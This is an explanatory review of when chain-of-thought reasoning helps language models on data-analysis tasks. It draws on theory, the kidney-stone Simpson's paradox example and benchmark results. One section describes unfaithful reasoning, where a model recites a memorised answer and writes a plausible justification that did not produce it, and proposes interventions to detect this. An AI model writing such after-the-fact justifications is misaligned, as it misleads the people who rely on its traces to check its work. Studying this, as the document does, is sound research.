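# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models on Analysis Tasks: When Intermediate Steps Help and When They Mislead

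## What chain of thought is and what an analysis task requires

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Given a table of surgical results and asked which of two treatments works better, a model can name one immediately, or it can first write out the success rates and compare them. Many people now use language models in the second way for hard problems, including the analysis of scientific data. They usually believe that the written steps make the answer more likely to be right, and that the steps show how the model reached it. For a given answer, one of these beliefs can hold without the other.

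### How a model writes an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one (often simply the most probable), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt $\mathbf{x}$ and an output of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is therefore a product of single-token predictions:

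$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \mathbf{x}, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so once the model has written an intermediate result, it can use that result when generating every later token.

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of output. A direct answer contains only the answer, for instance the tokens that spell 1854, and its first token already commits the model to most of the result. A chain of thought is a longer sequence that also contains other tokens, such as "1856 minus 2 equals 1854", and a person or program then has to find the answer in it.

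*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a word problem to compare answering directly with answering in steps. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model's direct answer is 27, which is wrong. When it writes out the steps, it calculates 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the correct answer, 9.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

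The idea is slightly older than the name. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write out the steps of an algorithm in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model learned to write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the sum, 86. They did this because a model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation, however hard the problem. Some writers still distinguish the two terms. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "scratchpad" for a workspace in which later steps store and reuse earlier results, and uses "chain of thought" for steps that are merely listed in order. Below, "chain of thought" covers both, since for most purposes both are intermediate text before an answer.

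Wei and colleagues replaced training with eight worked examples in the prompt, each containing a question, reasoning in ordinary language and an answer. Large models imitated the pattern on new questions. The researchers called this reasoning a "chain of thought" because it mimics the thinking that leads to an answer, whereas explanations usually come after the answer. They said it offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but acknowledged that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

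A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples too. They ran the model twice. The first prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out its reasoning. The second prompt repeated the question and that reasoning, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". On one set of arithmetic word problems, this raised a 2022 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%.

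Those results come from models that developers have long since replaced. Since late 2024, developers have trained what are called reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends on the final result. R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, is a well-known early example. Some models also have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the long chain of thought on or off, so researchers can compare the two within a single model. However, turning the mode off does not guarantee a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote steps by default when given a reasoning problem, so they checked where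 in each output the answer appeared.

Over these few years, researchers specified less and less about what the steps should contain. Nye and colleagues dictated an algorithm line by line, Wei and colleagues gave examples of a style, and Kojima and colleagues gave a single sentence. A reward for the final result leaves the wording of the steps almost entirely open, and by itself it does not require the steps to accurately record how the model reached its answer.

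The newest form of chain of thought includes actions as well as written reasoning. An agent is a model run in a loop that lets it write and execute code, read the results and continue. The full record of a run, called a trace, contains the written reasoning, the code, the tool calls and their outputs.

### The stages of an analysis

An analysis task requires drawing a conclusion from data or evidence. The analyst first reads the data to learn what each column records, who is in the sample, and in what order events happened. The analyst then chooses a method, does the computation, interprets the results as an answer to the original question, and reports a conclusion no stronger than the evidence allows. One full set of choices (variables, sample, model and test) is called a specification, and a competent analyst could often defend several specifications for the same data set.

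Analysis therefore differs from the arithmetic that made chain of thought well known. Sprague and colleagues define a problem as symbolic if it can be grounded in a natural and well agreed-upon formal system. Examples include 12 × 4 and any question $\mathbf{q}$ that a function can turn into a formal expression $S = f(\mathbf{q})$ for a solver to evaluate. Asking where on a river one can catch water in an upright cup is not symbolic, because there is no such system for it. Sprague and colleagues also split symbolic problems into a planning step, which produces the expression, and an execution step, which evaluates it.

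The computing stage of an analysis fits that definition, and an agent can hand it to a statistics package. Choosing the method resembles planning, except that the data often do not determine which plan is right. Reading and interpreting have no counterpart in $f$ or solve. An old set of medical results shows how much this can matter.

### The kidney-stone data

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as a success if, three months later, no stone remained or what remained was smaller than 2 mm. Treatment A is open surgery, and Treatment B is percutaneous nephrolithotomy, an operation through a small incision. Each group had 350 patients.

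| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A does better on both small and large stones, yet B does better overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

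The table is correct. A pooled rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, and the two treatments have very different weights. Large stones, which are harder to treat, made up 75% of A's cases but only 23% of B's. A's pooled rate therefore mostly reflects large stones (0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%), while B's mostly reflects small ones (0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%). A fairer comparison applies the same mix of patients to both treatments. With the mix in the whole group of 700, 51% small stones and 49% large, A's rate is about 83% and B's is about 78%, the reverse of the pooled rates.

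The split table is preferable because stone size influenced both which treatment a patient received and whether it worked. Doctors tried to avoid open surgery except for patients with very large stones, according to *Confounding*, an essay on Léon Bottou's website. Julious and Mullee (1994) used the study to illustrate confounding in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*. They wrote that confounding occurs when a third variable is strongly associated with both the exposure and the outcome, a definition Charig (1995) quoted in a reply under the same title. In the extreme case, confounding reverses the apparent effect.

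In some cases the pooled figures are a better guide than the subgroup figures. Suppose the same numbers came from a trial that assigned the two operations at random, and the rows separated patients who bled heavily during the operation from those who did not. Bleeding happens after the choice of treatment and partly because of it. If open surgery causes more bleeding, and bleeding lowers the chance of success, then comparing patients within each row hides part of the harm that open surgery does. The pooled row would then be the right one to use, and the better choice would be B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* points to a formal test, the back-door criterion, which helps decide between aggregate and subgroup figures. To apply it, an analyst needs a view of what causes what, and cannot get one from the counts alone.

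In the kidney-stone case, the conclusion depends on whether the analyst pools the patients or compares treatments within stone sizes. The arithmetic is correct either way, so recomputing every percentage would reveal no error. Choosing the right method requires learning at the reading stage that stone size came before the treatment and affected which one patients received. An analyst without the stone-size data can choose correctly only by suspecting that something is missing. The abstract of the 1986 paper, for example, gives only the pooled rates.

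The later stages of the analysis qualify this result. Each of the three differences in the table lies within two standard errors of zero (a standard error measures how far chance alone typically moves such a figure), so it is fair to say that A did better within both stone sizes, but not that A is proven better. No one has ruled out other confounders, either. The essay *Confounding* suggests the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could have affected both the choice of treatment and its success. The surgeons were also asking a broader question than whether A or B was better. Their best results came from a third treatment, shock waves from outside the body, with 92% success.

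### Four questions about one answer

Suppose a model receives the full table, writes a paragraph of reasoning, and concludes that A is the better treatment. Asking whether the reasoning is "good" combines four separate questions. Is the answer correct? Is each step valid, meaning that it follows from the data and earlier steps? Is the reasoning faithful, meaning that it reports the factors and steps that produced the answer? Is it plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader?

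A correct answer can rest on an invalid step. "A cured 192 large stones and B only 55, so A is better" reaches the right conclusion but ignores how many patients received each treatment. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and found that two had done so by coincidence. These were school word problems with open-ended numerical answers, where a wrong method seldom gives the right number. Bad reasoning is far more likely to give the right answer when a question has only two possible answers, A or B.

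Scoring can also hide good reasoning. On commonsense questions, Kojima and colleagues found that prompting for steps did not raise scores, although many chains were logically correct or contained only mistakes a person could understand. In one type of failure, the model reached several acceptable options and did not pick one.

People, like models, can easily write plausible text. In one worked example that Wei and colleagues put into their prompts, the question is where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were. Race tracks, deserts, apartments and roadblocks are ruled out as places without many people, leaving "populated areas". The answer is right and the reasoning reads smoothly, but race tracks are full of people on race days. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, use the same question to argue that the association between "people" and "populated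 areas" is strong enough to pick the option without any reasoning. A model could therefore write the elimination argument even if the association determined its answer.

That is a failure of faithfulness, and it could easily happen with the kidney-stone table, because the example is famous and a model may well have seen it many times in training. The model could recall the correct answer, A, and then write a valid and convincing comparison by stone size that had no influence on that answer. A trace can also reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect, as Nwadike and colleagues note. A model that pools the patients, writes that it pooled them and recommends B may be reporting exactly what it did. Its divisions are all correct, but it wrongly infers from the higher pooled rate that B is the better treatment.

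The four questions also call for different evidence. Correctness needs a reference answer, which real research usually lacks. For validity, Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks where possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying an agent's tool calls. Plausibility depends on readers' judgment, so measuring it means asking them. For faithfulness, Nwadike and colleagues propose an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the prompt, the written steps or the data to see whether the answer changes. If a model depends on a step, altering that step should alter the answer in a predictable way. An intervention can also show whether an answer is evidence-grounded, meaning that it changes as it should when someone withdraws or reverses the data. In the kidney stone example, one could swap the two column headings, so that B has the higher success rate for both stone sizes,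 and ask again. The answer should then change from A to B if the model works from the table, but it will stay A if the model recites the textbook example.

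## How writing steps changes what a model can compute

To pick treatment A from the kidney-stone table in a direct answer, a model has to read the counts, convert them to rates and compare the rates before it writes its first token. A good model may well manage this small task. But the structure of a language model's computation makes some other tasks impossible to complete before the first token, however good the model is.

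### The layers behind a single token

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a neural network built as a stack of layers. The network holds a list of numbers, called a state, for each token in the text. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token's state draw on the states of earlier tokens, and a second operation then processes each state separately. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

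$$h_i^{(l)} = F^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

The layer does this for all tokens at the same time. A result that first appears in layer 10 can feed layer 11, but never layer 9. A model with $L$ layers can therefore do at most $L$ sequential rounds of work before it outputs a token. A longer prompt gives it more states to process in parallel but doesn't add rounds.

Models do reason within this limit. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how multi-step reasoning works inside models, describes experiments on two-part questions like "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?" Early layers identify the linking fact (Mary Shelley) and later layers use it. Many wrong answers arose because the model identified the link in too late a layer. Moving the late result to an earlier layer and rerunning the computation from there could correct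 them.

Ordinary token generation has a similar effect. The new token enters at the first layer, so all $L$ layers can work on a result that had only just reached the last layer.

Suppose someone lines up five cups, swaps pairs of them many times, and asks which cup is now in the middle. A model that writes down the order after every swap can work out each new order from the last one it wrote and the next swap. A model that answers directly must combine all the swaps within its layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results the same way until one remains, which takes six rounds for 64 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

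### What the theorems establish

Two groups have proved theorems that formalize this picture. Both assume a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, and ask which problems it could solve, for inputs of any length $n$, with perfectly chosen weights. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that the range of solvable problems depends on how many tokens the model may write before answering.

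| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a very shallow parallel circuit can solve. This excludes following some simple step-by-step machines, such as the cup game |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, and still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass over the input, including the cup game |
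| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the class called P |

The exclusions in the first two rows rest on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists accept. The last row is the most striking because P includes sorting, averaging and fitting a regression. In the proof, each written token records one move of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and attention looks up the latest entry for the part of memory the machine reads next. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical.

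*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes models whose numerical precision stays at a fixed number of bits as the input grows. Such a model cannot decide whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s if it has to answer directly. If it can write $T$ tokens first, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ simple logic gates can solve. Each token records the output of one gate, which the model can then use as input to later gates.

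Li and colleagues showed why a very short chain adds nothing to what a model can compute. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 different chains, and a wide enough network can try all of them in parallel without writing any. Writing tokens that carry no information doesn't help either. Wei and colleagues had a model produce a row of dots as long as the missing reasoning, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues explain that the gain comes from storing intermediate results, which the dots don't do.

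They then trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, one of them a general version of the cup game. Without written steps, these models mostly scored about 20% on that task, the same as guessing among five objects. With steps, even models with few layers did well. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the models more information in training, the researchers trained further models to predict the same intermediate results without writing them down and reading them back. On the three tasks that are hard to do in parallel, those models did far worse than the ones that wrote steps, especially when they had few layers.

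The theorems support much weaker conclusions about the models people actually use. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their limits apply to every trained model, while their positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The limits also concern inputs that grow without bound, so they don't rule out a direct answer about a table with a dozen numbers. The tokens in the proofs are gate values and machine moves rather than sentences. A model that solves a problem needing more rounds than the stack has must keep its intermediate results somewhere in the text, but if the problem fits inside the stack, the text may contribute nothing. Only interventions on the written steps can show which case applies.

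### Counting records in a long text

Counting is a good test of how a real model uses its steps, because researchers know what every intermediate result should be. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered between 1 and 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Each record gave a city and its audit score, and the model had to report the number of records. The task resembles the reading stage of an analysis, such as counting the patients with large stones in a set of case notes. The team ran twelve comparisons on open-weight models, mostly between the same model with thinking mode on and off.

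With thinking off, accuracy fell sharply as the number of records rose, even in the shortest passages. Median accuracy was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but accuracy still fell as passages got longer. With five records in 1,000 tokens, thinking raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, from 37% to 100%. With the same number in 20,000 tokens, accuracy rose only from 33% to 43%.

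In a second task, each passage of about 10,000 tokens contained ten records, and the model had to give the city and score of one of them, such as the seventh. With thinking on, accuracy rose from 13% to 98% for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and from 26% to 78% for Gemma-4-E4B. Picking a record at random would score 10%, so Qwen without thinking was barely better than chance. The two modes also had different instructions and output limits (64 tokens versus 4,096), so the gain can't be attributed to thinking alone.

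Shan and colleagues then looked inside these two models. When Qwen gave a direct count, its attention as it answered was spread over most of the records, which they call broad retrieval. With thinking on, the model listed the records one by one, and before each item its attention focused on the next record in the passage, which they call targeted retrieval. They also used a simple classifier to predict how far along the count was, from first to tenth, based on the model's internal state at each record. The classifier was correct 46% of the time for direct answers and 98% for items in a written list, where the states for each position formed tight, separate clusters.

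A classifier can find information in a model's states that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the states changed the output. In lists without numbering, they replaced one item's state with the next item's, as if the model had already moved one record further. Qwen then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials, but never when they copied in the item's own state. In another test, they let Qwen finish its list and then blanked out the states for either the records in the passage or the list. Its accuracy stayed at 97% with the records blanked but fell to 1% with the list blanked, so by the time it answered, Qwen was relying on its own list and no longer on the original text.

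The theorems leave open whether training can teach a model to use its steps. In a small experiment, Shan and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers to count chosen letters in scrambled Shakespeare. The model whose training examples included a written list reached 95% accuracy, while the other stayed at about 21%. Ordinary next-token training on worked examples was therefore enough for a task this simple.

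### How errors add up

A list of records only works if the model finds every one. If each of $N$ steps fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the chance that none fails is $(1-\gamma)^N$. Shan and colleagues use this formula to roughly explain why thinking still fails when there are many records in a long text, where each lookup is also harder.

Suppose an analysis takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. Then $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, so about 36% of chains are free of error. Raising that to 95% would require 99.9% accuracy on each step.

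If the model rereads its work and repairs half of its errors, the failure rate per step drops to 1%. Since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$, about 61% of 50-step chains then contain no errors. This assumes that checking never introduces an error into a correct step. If it did so in one correct step in 200, the figure would be about 47%.

In real chains, errors tend to cluster, since a wrong intermediate result makes the next step more likely to be wrong. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more chains free of errors but makes the rest harder to correct. A chain that contains an error can still reach the right answer, either by luck or because the error is in a side calculation that the model never uses.

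*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared how often reasoning models and ordinary chat versions recover from failures in their reasoning, using matched pairs where these existed. The models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o read 15,282 outputs and marked failures such as invalid inferences, factual errors and skipped steps. The recovery rate is the share of outputs with at least one marked failure that still reached the right answer.

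| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (specialist knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reading) | 11.1% | 24.5% |
| VisualPuzzles (picture puzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (specialist knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |

Reasoning models recovered at least twice as often as ordinary models on three of the six benchmarks, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on LogiQA2. In the 50-step example, if every clean chain gives the right answer and the rest recover at the MATH-500 rates, reasoning models would be right 62% of the time and ordinary models 48%.

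These rates probably overstate how often models repair their reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues count a "lucky guess", which they define as a correct answer with wrong reasoning, as a failure, so every output with that mark counts as a recovery even though the model repaired nothing. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer while it marked failures, which may have influenced what it counted as one. Better evidence of repair comes from comparing only outputs with a marked failure. Those in which the model revised an earlier step were right 39 percentage points more often than the others. This is only an association, and it was weaker over all outputs. In one family of models that handle images, the accuracy advantage of outputs with a self-correction on MathVista shrank from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 6 points at 32 billion. Outputs that expressed doubt were less accurate, by about 14 points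 in the text models. Frequent doubts and revisions in a trace are therefore weak evidence that the model has caught its mistakes.

### When to hand the computation to code

The arithmetic above holds the error rate at 2% from the first step to the last. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the rate rises as the chain grows, because attention has to pick the current state of the problem out of an ever longer record of earlier ones. In their model the error rate at step $d$ is

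$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

and the chance that all of the first $m$ steps are right is at most

$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how fast attention degrades, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which it stays usable. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, their fitted error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. At 50 steps the bound is about 10%, compared with 36% if the error rate stayed at 2%. The bound falls to 50% after about 22 steps instead of 34. They call the depth at which measured accuracy crosses 50% the deterministic horizon, which lies between 19 and 31 across their main set of models.

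The main test is a puzzle in which the model must put a list into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, twelve models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved between 17% and 42% with written steps, and between 76% and 94% with access to a program that solves the puzzle exactly. Telling a model how many swaps the shortest solution takes added only 4 to 7 percentage points. Encouraging it to reason for longer added about 1 point, as did fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions. The gap between written steps and tool access was just as wide on database questions that require joining three or more tables, a task closer to data analysis. Access to the tool raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on these questions from 36% to 93%.

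Code helps because its length does not depend on the number of steps. A loop that applies a thousand swaps is no longer than one that applies ten, and the computer executes it exactly. The model can then make mistakes only in writing those few lines or reporting their output. If $q$ is the chance that it does both correctly, code is more accurate than written steps whenever $q > (1-\gamma)^N$, again assuming that each of the $N$ steps has the same error rate $\gamma$. With 98% accuracy per step, $q$ has to exceed 94% for a 3-step calculation, 36% for 50 steps and 13% for 100.

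In the puzzle test $q$ was unusually high, since the model only had to call a perfect solver. The remaining failures came from formatting and copying mistakes. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on what delegation can gain. The solver was ahead at every depth they measured, but the models already got more than 85% right without it at up to 10 swaps, so it may not be worth adding there. With imperfect tools, they expect there could be a depth below which written steps are the better choice. An agent analysing data is in this less certain position because it has to write most of its own code.

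Guo and colleagues' explanation is less secure than their comparison. They interpret the fine-tuning result as a sign of an architectural limit, but it comes from one small model and a modest amount of training data. They estimate that the spreading of attention they measured accounts for only about a tenth of the rise in error that their model requires. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort, and all twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so 19 to 31 steps is not a limit on current systems. One of the three researchers also works for two AI companies that may have a commercial interest in tool use, though they state that the companies had no part in the study. Their results don't conflict with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, because it concerns perfectly chosen weights rather than those produced by training.

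The case for code is strongest when each step has exactly one right outcome and a single mistake ruins the result, as in filtering rows, merging tables or fitting a regression. This is roughly what Sprague and colleagues call execution. Code does not prevent errors in the plan, such as pooling the kidney-stone patients.

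## Analysis tasks on which written steps raise accuracy

Written steps help most with the computation in an analysis, where the evidence is also strongest. Large models classify scientific evidence more accurately with thinking mode on, though researchers have tested this on only a few tasks. Steps may also help models choose a better method, but this is much less certain because the most relevant benchmark, on hypothesis tests, does not compare the same model with and without written steps.

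### Prompted models in 2024

Sprague and colleagues screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 comparisons. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. The researchers don't count this 0.7-point difference as a success, because steps use more computation. A fair comparison would give direct answering as much computation, for example by combining its answers to several prompts.

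Published comparisons may favour tasks on which a method works, so the team also ran its own, testing 14 models on 20 datasets. These were ordinary models available in 2024, which wrote steps because the prompt asked them to. Written steps raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by up to 41.6 points on MATH, a set of harder problems. They made little or no difference on questions about commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

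Written steps also raised accuracy on some of the less mathematical datasets. The researchers tested all 14 models on 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and "soft reasoning", meaning questions in ordinary language that need more than a simple inference. After a strict correction for multiple testing, 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a significant gain. Of those, 26 came from MMLU and MMLU Pro, two large collections of exam questions from many subjects.

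To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split the exam questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. On the other questions, written steps barely changed accuracy. The sign is a rough marker of calculation and can mislead in data analysis. A model working on the kidney-stone table would probably write an equals sign when computing a success rate, but deciding whether to compare patients within stone sizes involves no equation.

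MuSR, a set of long stories that includes murder mysteries, is perhaps closer to real analysis. The mysteries follow a simple rule that the murderer has a motive, the means and an opportunity, but the model needs common sense to work out from the story which suspect meets each condition. Written steps raised accuracy on MuSR significantly for six of the 14 models. Steps may therefore help when an analyst must apply explicit criteria to untidy evidence, as in deciding whether a case report meets a diagnostic definition.

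### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues then tried to find which part of solving symbolic problems accounts for the gain. In one of their word problems, Courtney counted 48 people, and Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a Python program for mathematics, or as logical formulas for logic puzzles. Then either the model gave the answer immediately, the model worked through the plan in steps, or software ran the plan.

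Models that had a plan but answered immediately achieved only part of the gain over a direct answer. Strong results usually required working through the plan, especially in mathematics. Using software to carry out the plan worked even better in most settings, although plans the software couldn't read were marked wrong or, on multiple-choice questions, replaced with a random guess.

So written steps mainly helped these models calculate, which an agent can leave to code. The experiment provides little evidence about whether steps improve the plan when several plans are possible, as with the kidney-stone table, because the wording of the Courtney problem determines which quantity to divide by which.

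### What changed with reasoning models

Asking a model to reason step by step now matters much less, because reasoning models do so anyway. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight such models on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a test of multiple-choice questions about arguments and passages. Sprague and colleagues had found little or no gain from written steps on LSAT questions.

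Ku gave the models 1,037 questions from past tests under three prompts. The first asked for the answer, the second told the model to identify the premises and conclusion and to eliminate each wrong option with reasons, and the third demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. A researcher who varied only the prompt would conclude that reasoning in steps has no effect on this exam.

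Ku then turned thinking off in these two models, the only ones of the eight that allowed it. Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on the logical reasoning questions. For a model with 98% accuracy, an 8-point fall would raise the number of wrong answers per hundred from two to ten. The models' training data may have included the older test questions, which would probably make the difference smaller, since a model can give a memorized answer without working it out.

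A long chain of thought does not guarantee high accuracy, however. Ku also tested two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They produced chains in the same format but scored 57% and 63%, compared with 98% for DeepSeek-R1.

The difference between types of task persists in newer comparisons. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares thinking and non-thinking modes when models judge the quality of other answers. In the reasoning category, the thinking mode alone was right on 16.6% of items and the non-thinking mode alone on 1.7%, a net gain of about 15 points from thinking. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%. These results are useful evidence about checking an analysis, which also involves following someone else's argument, although none of the items was a full data analysis.

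*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep thinking when told not to, which is a problem for all comparisons between thinking on and thinking off. If a model still writes some steps with thinking off, the comparison is between long and short reasoning, and where reasoning helps, the measured difference understates its total benefit.

### Classifying astronomical alerts

*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task much closer to scientific work. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey of the northern sky, issues an alert whenever something appears to have changed. For each alert, a model received a new image, an older reference image and the difference between them, along with 19 measurements and other details. It had to classify the alert as a false detection, an asteroid, a supernova, a variable star or an active galactic nucleus, which is a bright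 galaxy centre powered by a black hole. The 1,500 alerts included 300 of each kind, so guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 44.3% | +9.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.7% | 51.1% | +7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.5% | 26.7% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.3% | 8.4% | −13.9 |

The three largest models gained much more than chance would produce. For comparison, a group of human experts scored about 31% on a subset of the alerts.

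Thinking did not help models read the measurements, because they made no errors with or without it when restating the six fields that Chen and colleagues checked. Copying a labelled value is much easier than counting records scattered through a long text, a task on which Shan and colleagues found large gains from thinking.

Thinking improved accuracy most clearly when the models had to decide whether an object belonged to the solar system. It added 10.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.9 for Qwen3.5-397B and 8.5 for GPT-5.4. A plausible reason is that the decision combines several clues, which a model can weigh together once it has written them down. An asteroid moves, so the older image should show nothing at that position, and the survey should have few earlier detections there.

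The results were less consistent for the final choice between a supernova, a variable star and an active galactic nucleus. On alerts where a model had made the earlier decisions correctly, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.2 points, made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.7, and lowered Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy by 13.2 points. The alerts compared with and without thinking weren't all the same, though, because thinking also changed which alerts a model got right in the earlier decisions.

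Each model identified fewer than 8% of the active galactic nuclei and misclassified most of the rest as variable stars. Chen and colleagues suggest giving models a record of each object's brightness over time, which written reasoning cannot replace.

The fall for the smallest model may mostly reflect unfinished answers. The standard errors imply that only about 320 of its 1,500 thinking runs produced decisions that the researchers could score. Its overall accuracy corresponds to about 126 correct answers, or roughly 40% of those 320. By the same estimate, Qwen3.5-35B finished about 970 runs with thinking on and got about 41% of them right, compared with about 26% of nearly 1,500 with thinking off. The unfinished alerts may have been harder, so these percentages don't prove that thinking improved the small models' judgement. But they suggest that a score can fall because a model never reaches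 an answer rather than because it reasons badly.

Each model also rated its own reasoning on every alert, and thinking made these ratings less useful for Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model. With thinking off, its ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than those of any other run, but with thinking on, it gave high ratings to easy and difficult alerts alike. A scientist using it with thinking on would get more correct classifications but less warning about which ones to check.

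### Matching codes and predicting people

Some classification tasks give a model no clues to combine. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested models on assigning standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Thinking mode did not improve the accuracy of the Qwen3 models and often reduced it, although the score for partly correct codes rose slightly. Choosing a code depends heavily on knowing the code list, and written steps can't provide a code the model never learned. Thinking took between 8 and 37 seconds per question instead of a fraction of a second, so the researchers ran it on only 10% of the test data, which makes the result less certain than the one for direct answers.

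*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) found in a much larger test that written steps made little difference to accuracy. It used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, to check whether a model could predict how a particular person would answer new questions. For each of 500 people, the model received background facts and up to 728 of the person's other answers, then predicted their responses to 183 questions. Thinking changed average accuracy by at most 2 points for each of three models.

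Accuracy in this study measures how close a prediction is to the person's real answer. Predicting 6 when the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. A model can score well by giving typical answers, and one model with no information about the person still reached 65% to 66%. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore also measured how well each model predicted who would score higher than whom, using the correlation between predicted and real answers across people. Thinking raised this correlation by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, but made no clear difference for Ministral 3. For Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, it did not bring the average prediction closer to the real answer. Thinking may therefore help a researcher who wants to rank respondents, but one who needs each person's answer would gain almost nothing, and thinking took 3 to 21 times longer.

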